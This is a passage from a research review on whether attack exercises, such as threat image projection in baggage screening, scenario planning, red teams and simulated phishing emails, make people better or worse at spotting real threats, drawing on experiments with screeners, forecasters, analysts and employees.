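Sensitivity rose substantially, and it rose most for home-made bombs, which screeners hardly ever see in daily life or at work. By the end they found bombs almost as well as guns. (For security reasons, the paper does not print the actual values of d′.)

The test contained pairs of threats that looked alike, and the training program included only one of each pair. A companion study used this to measure transfer. According to Michel and colleagues, training on one gun, bomb or other device helped screeners find its untrained partner, but the same was not true of knives. A knife has few distinctive features, and at an angle it can look like a pen. (The result for knives was not consistent, since at one of the study's two airports screeners did improve on the untrained ones.)

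The companion study also had comparison groups of screeners at the same two airports who spent the same months on other training programs. Their scores on the untrained items rose little or not at all. Screeners who practised intensively on known threats became better than these colleagues at finding threats they had not practised on. This is the closest the baggage research comes to a decisive test of whether such practice makes people miss unfamiliar threats, and the result suggests that it does not.

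Michel and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained items resembled the trained ones, so screeners may have recognised them simply because they looked familiar. Recognising similar items is still useful at an airport, where most guns look alike, but the result is little evidence of how well screeners would spot a weapon unlike any in the library.

### Threats that hardly ever come

The experiments so far are also unrealistic because threats appear so often. Half of Brunstein and Gonzalez's bags contained one, and so did a fifth of McCarley's. Most working screeners will never see a real bomb. Doctors who read breast scans also rarely find cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

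People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the targets are identical. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which participants missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Training does not eliminate the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in screeners who had just finished their training.

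Several things seem to contribute. People who rarely find anything give up sooner, so they inspect less of the bag before declaring it safe. They may also demand more evidence before they call an object a weapon, which is a change in the criterion, as in the fake-ID experiment described earlier. And after hundreds of harmless bags, they may press the "safe" button before they have registered what they saw.

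The prevalence effect, unlike the other findings in this section, counts in favour of exercises. If people miss attacks because attacks are rare, artificial attacks should help by making them less rare.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports already do this through what is in effect a continuous attack exercise. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener catches it, the software shows that the threat was fictional. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system makes threats more frequent and gives screeners feedback they otherwise lack. Airports also use it to grade screeners. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of the fictional threats must retrain and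 pass a test before they can go back to work.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that practice could keep people alert. The researchers used letters instead of luggage, asking 102 students to look for a T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of 250 ordinary displays. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among these, all containing a T, and after each one showed the student where the T had been. For the others, the extra displays came in one batch in the middle, and half of them contained a T.

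Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, compared with a block that had no extras. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students seem to have become more sensitive, not just more willing to say yes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a team led by Jeremy Wolfe had earlier tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms.

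Becker and colleagues then had students look for two letters at once, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The benefit for each letter depended on that frequency. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the students' eyes went more readily to items that shared features with the letter they had seen most often, not because they inspected more of each display or settled for weaker evidence.

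This result is quite close to what people fear from attack exercises. The extra displays drew attention towards whatever they contained. By the same reasoning, an airport with a library full of gun images would keep its screeners alert to guns. This would count as harm only if people found the neglected letter less often than with no extra displays.

Threat image projection may also work less well in an airport than letters do in a laboratory, partly because the fictional threats can look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images that their own airport's machines had produced. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, after a correction for how the researchers had picked the sample. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The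 faults were mostly in images of loose items in trays, 65% of which had one, compared with 8% when the software put the threat inside a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the faults instead of the weapons, but the study did not test whether they did, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose.

In breast screening, a fictional threat would be a scan with a known cancer inserted into the doctor's workload. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that such scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader is an expensive remedy, and inserted scans could still help even if they were less effective.

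The grades are a further weakness. Airports usually grade screeners by the share of fictional threats they catch, which, like most exercise records, leaves out false alarms. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. In a US red-team test that ABC News reported in 2015, undercover investigators got fake bombs and banned weapons past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The two figures come from different countries, and the investigators were testing the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the gap does not measure how much fictional threats inflate screeners' grades. But it is a good reason not to treat 88% as the chance of catching a terrorist.

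### Looking straight at the gorilla

People can also miss something large and strange because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known study of experts, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

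Drew and colleagues gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. The radiologists were, if anything, slightly more likely to notice it, so their result doesn't show that expertise narrows people's vision. The experts and beginners who missed the gorilla did so because they had been told to look for nodules.

This suggests that whether people notice an unfamiliar attack depends more on what they are looking for at the time than on what they practised in earlier exercises. Guards told to watch for a truck bomb may overlook a man with a drone even if they have never rehearsed for trucks. An exercise contributes to the miss if it leads managers to give that order, but managers could also give it because of a threat assessment alone.

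### From bags to reports

An analyst reading intelligence reports does a rather different task from an airport screener. The participants in these experiments were also often students, and *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* warns that airports select screeners for their visual abilities and then train them for years. This second difference is probably less serious, because the prevalence effect and the dependence on familiar images both appeared among professionals too.

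The bigger difference is that McCarley's participants only had to learn to piece together the outline of a half-hidden knife, whereas analysts usually see the report and then have to decide what it means. People in Washington read the Peruvian embassy's message about Pearl Harbor but didn't believe it. Something similar can happen even at a checkpoint. Before 11 September 2001, American rules allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a screener could have recognised a hijacker's knife and still allowed it through.

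Analysts also have much less chance to learn from their mistakes. Most participants in these experiments found out within seconds whether they had been right, whereas an analyst may wait for months, and if the enemy calls off the attack, may never find out. Practice on single images also doesn't prepare analysts for the way a report's meaning can depend on another report that arrives three weeks later or is withheld by a different agency.

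The findings about shapes are therefore the least likely to carry over to analysts. The effects of rarity and instructions are more likely to, because they concern what people expect and are trying to find, and analysts have expectations and instructions too. It also seems sensible for scenario writers to vary the kind of attack, rather than the details of one attack. But nobody in these studies had to weigh written evidence for competing explanations, which is the skill that failed in 1941.

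## Does working through scenarios widen or narrow an analyst's judgement?

An analyst choosing between explanations needs a list of them, and a scenario exercise supplies part of that list. Psychologists have studied for decades how such lists change people's estimates of likelihood. They mostly ask people for probabilities, so their results bear mainly on the fear that people who rehearse a threat will overestimate its likelihood and underestimate the likelihood of other explanations.

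### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

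Another group saw a tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". People with the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to that category and 39% to those three causes combined. People with the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there and assigned the other 33 points to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too gave the category only about half the share they should have.

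An organisation that rehearses truck bombs, gunmen and hostage-taking every year has something like a shortened tree. Its staff may know that other attacks exist and still greatly underestimate how likely they are. But the participants in the experiment didn't rehearse anything, so a written list of threats with the same gaps could do the same harm, and an exercise might not add to that harm.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the mistake. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The right remedy depends on the explanation. Telling staff that the official list is incomplete can help if they trust it too much, but it will do little if they cannot think of anything to add.

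*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the same effect in earlier experiments in which students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. Separate estimates for attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by anybody else added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. A planner who divides truck bombs into three scenarios and leaves cyberattacks as one may therefore make truck bombs seem more likely without giving any information about how often they occur.

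### Imagining a single outcome

Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Explaining an event has a similar effect. Lee Ross and his colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain why he might later have done something, such as run for political office. They then judged that event more likely, even if they had known all along that it was hypothetical.

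Players in a tabletop exercise picture an attack and spend an afternoon working out how it would unfold, so they will probably leave thinking an attack is more likely. That can be justified if they discover something about the real risk during the exercise, such as a side gate with no lock. Otherwise, they have no reason to raise their estimate, because a facilitator's story is not evidence that anybody is planning an attack.

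Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who pictured themselves with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Schelling hoped that thinking seriously about a strange contingency would make it seem less improbable, but Sherman's result suggests that this depends on whether people can picture it. A far-fetched exercise that players struggle to picture could leave them more dismissive of the threat than before.

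### When every outcome becomes more likely

These experiments mostly involved one outcome at a time, and an obvious remedy is to give people several. Consultants sell scenario planning to companies partly by arguing that imagining a wide range of futures should make managers less confident in the one they expect.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios. He had spent nearly 20 years collecting their predictions, and had found that they were barely more accurate than giving each of three outcomes an equal chance. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, predicted more accurately than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything.

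In the scenario exercises, experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will occur. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average total for Canada was 158%.

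An invented expert with a similar total shows what this does to a forecast.

| | Before | After the exercise | After, corrected to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest breaks up | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% |

The expert seems hardly to have changed their mind about Canada staying together, but now also gives Quebec a 90% chance of leaving. The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 160%, when they should total 100%. The last column corrects this by subtracting 20 points from each outcome. Even after this correction, the estimated chance that Quebec leaves has doubled from 25% to 50%, though the expert has only imagined scenarios in between.

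Tetlock's explanation is that as the stories become more specific, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most, while hedgehogs, who scoffed at odd possibilities, were affected less.

According to Caplan, the experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence of harm than the totals. A total of 158% is wrong whatever happens to Canada, but an event with a true chance of 30% usually doesn't happen, so its failure to happen doesn't show that raising its probability was a mistake. The exercises also covered only two subjects.

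The experts took more possibilities seriously, which isn't quite the narrowing that people fear from attack exercises. An organisation that issues a warning whenever a threat passes 30% would probably issue more warnings about everything, including many false alarms. Judgement would narrow if the experts worked through scenarios for only some of the possibilities. If the expert in the table had worked through only the complete break-up of Canada and then made the total come to 100%, the combined probability of the other two outcomes would have had to fall by as much as that one's rose.

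### Teaching people to build scenarios

Tetlock later helped to run a much larger test, and its results favoured scenarios. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that Tetlock's team ran during the tournament.

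In the first year the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups had no training, three had about 45 minutes of scenario training, and three had about 45 minutes of probability training. Within each set of three, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and lay them out in decision trees. It also taught them to avoid mistakes Tetlock's experts had made, such as predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to beware of overconfidence.

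The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast for each outcome and what happened:

B = Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability a person gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

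Overall, scenario training improved accuracy over no training, and probability training improved it further. The table shows the simple average of scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario training | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability training | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

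People with scenario training did better than untrained people mainly in the first week, when they had the least information. After that the two groups were about level, whereas people with probability training kept their lead. Early on, it may help to remember what could happen. Once there is news to weigh, knowing how often such things happen seems to help more than having another scenario. However, the averages are rough, and volunteers chose which questions to answer.

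Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the probability course. The best-known figure from the tournaments comes from a later version of that course, called CHAMPS KNOW. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that, over four years, people who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of an untrained control group. The course, which took less than an hour, taught probabilistic reasoning and some political knowledge, so the improvement can't be counted as a benefit of scenario exercises. Chang and colleagues also could not tell which part of the course helped most.

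The warning about totals is one likely reason scenarios helped here when they had confused Tetlock's experts. Another is that most of the tournament's questions had only two outcomes and asked for a single number. A forecaster who gave Berlusconi a 70% chance of leaving automatically gave him a 30% chance of staying, so the error that produced a total of 158% could hardly arise.

The volunteers also learned a general method and applied it to events they had not practised on. This is good evidence of transfer and counts against the idea that thinking in scenarios narrows judgement. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of rehearsing a single attack in detail, because nobody in the tournament did that.

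### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have their own methods for making analysts consider more than one explanation. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as most likely.

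This can give strange answers. Mandel and colleagues imagine a hypothesis that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. It scores −2. A rival that almost nothing supports and one piece mildly contradicts scores −1, so it ranks higher.

Fifty British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, took part in a test of the method. Half, chosen at random, had just trained in the method and used it on the problem, while the others worked however they liked. Both groups had to give the probability that a man from an imaginary region belonged to each of its four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common each of 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) was in each tribe, and which of the 12 the man had.

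| | Used the method | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per tribe | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of ratings with the real usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The method did not make the analysts more accurate. Those who used it did slightly worse, but with 25 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average. The method did make analysts far better at judging which pieces of evidence were useful, but this does not seem to have improved their answers. Analysts who judged the evidence well were hardly more accurate than the rest in the group that used the method, but clearly more accurate in the group that worked however they liked. Teaching people which evidence matters may therefore not be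 enough to make them draw the right conclusion from it, so an exercise that goes over a list of warning signs may not teach both.

The analysts also gave probabilities that the man was friendly and that he was hostile, which depended on his tribe. The two added up to 98% without the method and 95% with it, close to the correct 100%. With the same evidence, the same analysts made large errors only when they had four outcomes to consider, much as Tetlock's experts did.

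A simple calculation improved accuracy more than the training did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four answers to total 100%, much as in the last column of the Canadian table, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of many analysts cut it by 61% in all. The adjustment corrects numbers that are too high overall, but does little for an analyst who has put the tribes in the wrong order, as many had.

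Supporters of the method could fairly object that the problem came with a complete list of tribes. A grid is partly meant to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have left out, and this experiment gave them no chance to do so. The experiment is strong evidence that the method does not help people weigh the explanations they already have, which was the difficulty with the Peruvian embassy's message in 1941. It is still unknown whether the method would have led more people to include Hawaii on their lists.

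### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Another approach is to appoint somebody to disagree. Betts, as described earlier, expected leaders to discount objections from a person whose job is to object, and laboratory experiments partly support him. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which somebody played one of three versions of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues found something similar among about 200 German employees and managers. Groups that already agreed mostly asked for information that supported their view, and genuine disagreement reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

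An appointed critic can still help. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. An organisation may also have no sincere dissenter, or have one who has learned to keep quiet. It makes sense to look first for people who really disagree, and to appoint a critic if there are none. Israeli military intelligence, for example, has a permanent unit that acts as a critic.

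A red team that studies an enemy's options has the same weakness as a devil's advocate, and it may also focus its audience too narrowly on one attack. Its members usually present a plan of attack and explain why it would work, and Ross's experiment suggests that an audience that follows the explanation will come to think that plan more likely. This is useful if the audience had been ignoring the possibility, but they can then fixate on it. Presenting several quite different plans should reduce this risk. This is all inference from other experiments, because controlled tests of analytic red teams are scarce, and tests of red teams that break into computers or AI models measure something else.

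Agencies have mostly experience to go on. In *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, Fishbein and Treverton (2004) reviewed techniques for challenging assumptions and considering alternative outcomes. They concluded that American agencies used these techniques only occasionally, usually as an addition to a finished analysis, and that the techniques had not been particularly effective. One of their examples is a secret report from early 1941 in which senior Navy officers explored a torpedo attack by carrier-based aircraft. (This may be Martin and Bellinger's estimate, although that was a joint paper with the Army.) Officials read the report with interest, then set it aside. The officers had already imagined the right attack, so more imagination would not have helped.

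Fishbein and Treverton also think these techniques are better suited to analysing hostile governments than terrorist groups. A government has a limited number of realistic options, so a team of analysts can list most of them. Terrorist groups are smaller, more numerous and less bound by precedent, so any list of what they might do will be incomplete. After 11 September 2001, critics said that analysts had worried so much about bombs on aircraft that they overlooked the use of aircraft as weapons. Fishbein and Treverton would replace occasional exercises with a continuous habit of asking how the current view might be wrong, an idea they share with Weick. They admit that nobody can say with confidence whether this would improve warning.

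### Building an exercise that leaves room for other attacks

The experiments suggest how an organisation could get the benefit of scenarios without most of the distortion. First, it should use more than one. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining an outcome had less effect on people's estimates if they also explained a different plausible outcome. The scenarios have to involve different kinds of attack, because three truck-bomb scenarios would only make truck bombs seem more likely.

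Using several scenarios brings back the problem of probabilities that total 158%, so participants should also write down a probability for each scenario and make the total 100%. Then, to rate one threat as more likely, they have to say which others are less likely. But this rule does harm when the list is incomplete. A security team that rehearses three attacks and divides 100% among them has in effect given every other attack a probability of zero.

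The list therefore needs a line for "something else", and the fault trees show that people who guess at its probability will set it too low. Past cases can provide a better figure, and the probability course taught forecasters to use them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a stadium's managers look up 20 attacks on similar places and find that six were of a kind the victims had not planned for. They could start by giving "something else" 30%, then divide the remaining 70% among the attacks on their list. If the staff want to raise the truck bomb from 25% to 40% after rehearsing it, somebody should ask what they learned that justifies the extra 15 points, and why those points should come out of "something else".

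Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people who rehearse attacks. The evidence for its parts comes from studies about cars, elections and imaginary tribes, and all of them measure the probabilities people write down. A guard can't look out for "something else" the way they can look out for a truck, so a probability for "something else" is more useful to whoever sets the budget. An organisation that gives a 30% probability to attacks it has not thought of has a reason to pay for monitoring that does not depend on any one scenario.

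## Do simulated phishing attacks make staff better at spotting real ones?

Researchers have tested one kind of attack exercise, the mock phishing email, on large numbers of people at work. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to give up a password or open a harmful file. Software records who clicks the link in the mock email and who then types in a password. Those people usually land on a web page that tells them they failed a test, points out the clues they missed and gives advice. The industry calls this embedded training. The idea is that people learn best just after a mistake.

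Participants in these studies are busy with real work and don't know they are in an experiment, so the results are more realistic than those from a laboratory.

### A training page that seemed to backfire

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw an optional training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The other half did not see one.

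| | Training page | No training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,593 | 3,087 |
| Dangerous actions | 2,730 | 2,155 |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 801 | 647 |

The halves were about the same size, so employees with the training page took about 27% more dangerous actions. The absolute difference is small, roughly 4.6% of emails against 3.7%, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

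Lain and colleagues suspect that the training page gave employees a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and got 151 complete replies. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack.

This is one of the few attempts to measure false reassurance in exercise participants, but the evidence is weak. Few people replied, and employees who never saw the page might trust their company just as much. Nobody checked whether the people who felt safest were the ones who clicked again.

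In another survey, *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) questioned 408 employees of a manufacturer just after they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Those who had clicked were more stressed, and they were less confident that they could recognise phishing (3.6 on a five-point scale, against 4.1). Less confident people may have been more likely to click, though 18 of those who had clicked wrote comments suggesting that the mistake had made them less confident. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since an employee can come away trusting the IT department more and themselves less.

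### Ten lures at a hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Each month for eight months in 2023, it sent every employee one simulated phishing email from a set of ten. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page if they clicked. The page was either plain text or an interactive set of questions, and its advice was either general or about the email they had clicked on. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

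Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of phishing email made far more difference, as the results for six of the ten emails show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
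| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

A manager who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see the failure rate drop from about 31% to 2%, and could easily credit the training.

One reason for the small effect is that few people completed the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who had completed an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who had not, but they may simply have been more careful.

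With the plain pages, the odds of failing rose by about 18% for each extra session a person completed. This is only weak support for the earlier finding of harm, because only people who keep failing can complete several sessions, and Ho and colleagues' adjustment for past failures may not remove all the differences between these people and other staff. On average, the groups with plain pages did slightly better than the control group. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial, led by Deanna Caputo, that found no significant difference either way. The harm Lain and colleagues found may therefore be particular to one company or one page. A training page that people are free to ignore most likely has very little effect.

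### An exercise compared with no exercise

In both large trials, the control group also received the simulated emails. The trials therefore measured what the training page adds, and they can't show whether the exercise as a whole helps or harms. If the fake emails made everybody warier or more careless, the change would occur in both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) tested simulated phishing and phishing advice, separately and together, on 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. In November 2015, one group received a fake email asking them to link their account to their mobile phone. That evening, everyone in the group learned that it was fake, whether or not they had clicked. A second group received three emails with illustrated advice about phishing, a third received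 both the fake email and the advice, and a control group received neither. Forty days after the first fake email, all four groups received a new one, which said their mailbox was full.

In the control group, 22% gave away their password, compared with 16% of those who had received the advice, 14% of those who had received the earlier fake, and 13% of those who had received both. One exercise therefore prevented about a third of the failures, and adding written advice made almost no further difference. The true effect may be larger, because one division had posted a notice about the earlier fake that its control group could also read.

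This may have worked better than the training pages partly because everybody in the group heard about the exercise, while embedded training reaches only those who click. Baillon and colleagues also admit that employees may have become careful because they now suspected their employer could see who gave away a password.

In the same experiment, about 15% of staff in the groups that received both fakes clicked on the first, and more than 20% clicked on the second. Without a control group, the ministry would have concluded from this increase that the exercise had made its staff worse, when it had made them better. The second email was probably harder to spot, or the first debriefing came sooner and stopped some people from clicking.

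*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of a workforce of more than 1,300, reports that unsafe actions fell by 52% over six to eight months of simulations and training. That figure compares the workforce with itself at an earlier date, not with untrained colleagues. The training may have caused the whole fall, but easier emails or staff warning one another about the tests could also have caused it.

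### A lesson or a reminder?

If people close the training page within seconds, any benefit must come from something else. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being reminded that attacks exist. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. After a first mistake, some saw a training page. Others got a warning email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. Some got both, and the control group did not learn that the email had been a test.

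The table covers people who entered their details at least once.

| After the first mistake | Did so for two emails | Did so for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email worked about as well as the training page, although it didn't teach employees how to recognise phishing. Training that other employees received a day late worked just as well. Promising employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing made no difference. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly said they already knew the rules on the page, but had been in a hurry and had not been thinking about phishing.

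Lain and colleagues conclude that the exercise works as a reminder. They may be right, but an email copied to an employee's manager is a threat as well as a reminder, and every group that received a reminder also received a threat or a lesson. The numbers are also small, since 7.9% of the control group in the table is ten people.

They also suggest that the effect of reminders fades. This could explain why the 15-month trial, which spaced its emails further apart, found no benefit, but not why it found harm.

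The 15-month trial also tested a much more direct reminder, a banner on top of the simulated emails saying that they looked suspicious. Two-thirds of the participants were given banners. People who saw a banner took about a third as many dangerous actions as those who did not, and a banner that listed reasons worked no better than a short one. But the company put banners only on the simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test.

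### Does practice on one lure leave people open to another?

One employee told Schöps and colleagues that phishing emails keep evolving and that nobody can simulate every possibility. Simulations may narrow what staff look for, so that people who have learned to distrust an urgent password reset will trust a phishing email that makes a friendly request for help.

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, emails that relied on urgency or authority fooled fewer people than those that appealed to trust and altruism, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). The researchers think employees may have grown used to the first kind through real attacks and training exercises. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so this gap is not evidence that the exercises did harm.

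The Dutch experiment is more informative because its control group had no practice. Employees who had practised on an email about mobile phones did better than the control group on one about a full mailbox. The benefit carried over, as it did for airport screeners who saw guns they had not trained on. But both emails were disguised as internal ministry messages, asked for a password and contained similar mistakes, so the second was hardly a new kind of attack.

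The hospital trial allows a better test, although Ho and colleagues did not present it as one. Two of the training groups got advice about the exact email that had fooled them, and two got general advice. If specific lessons narrow people's attention, the first two groups should have done worse, because the lure was almost always different the next month. Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rate was 12.0% with either kind of advice and 13.8% in the control group. Trained staff did worse than the control group on only one lure, the Outlook password reset, and only by a fraction of a percentage point. This is fairly good evidence that these training pages did not narrow staff's attention, although the pages could not have had that effect on staff who didn't read them.

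In an experiment where people did take in the advice, its type mattered. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises work by Matthew Jensen and colleagues (2017), who gave some people at a university further training in rules for spotting phishing and taught others mindfulness techniques for dealing with email. Ten days later, 13.4% of those with the rule-based training responded to a simulated email asking for their university login details, compared with 7.5% of those with the mindfulness training. A general habit of attention seems to protect people better than a longer list of clues. This doesn't mean the clues made anybody worse, since both groups had some training.

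All of these trials used email. An employee who has learned to distrust links might still give a password to a caller claiming to be from the IT department, and none of the trials tested whether practice with email makes that more or less likely.

### What clicks leave out

An employee who does not click on a simulated phishing email may not have recognised it as phishing. They may have been on holiday or deleted it unread. At the manufacturer that Schöps and colleagues studied, 27% of employees clicked on the simulated email and 18% reported it with the company's button. The other 55% did neither, and nobody knows how many of them noticed something wrong.

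The trials also measured only how staff responded to fake attacks, not to legitimate email, so they can't show whether trained staff had become better at telling the two apart (a higher d′) or just more suspicious of everything (a lower criterion). If exercises work mainly as reminders, greater suspicion is the likelier result, and staff would probably also ignore or report more legitimate email. This could be harmful in a hospital, where an ignored email may be about a patient. Baillon and colleagues had no data on how staff treated legitimate email, though the ministry's security staff did not complain of many false reports. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting.

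None of the trials compared how trained and untrained staff responded to real attacks. The closest evidence is a survey of 7,089 organisations in South Korea, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that train their staff thoroughly probably also have better filters and update their software sooner, so training may explain only part of the difference.

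Some employees may dismiss a real attack as another test, a mistake that has more serious consequences in other kinds of emergency. The evidence from phishing comes from 25 interviews in a 2024 study by Lain and colleagues. Some employees had mistaken a test for a real attack. Others believed that nearly all the phishing they got at work was a test and that failing had few consequences. One had been certain that two of the emails were bad but opened them anyway. Most interviewees had failed at least two tests, and all were volunteers, so the interviews show that such attitudes exist but not how common they are. They also suggest that exercises could do harm that click rates would miss, because an employee who thinks "this is only a test" may have recognised the email as phishing.

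### The reporting button

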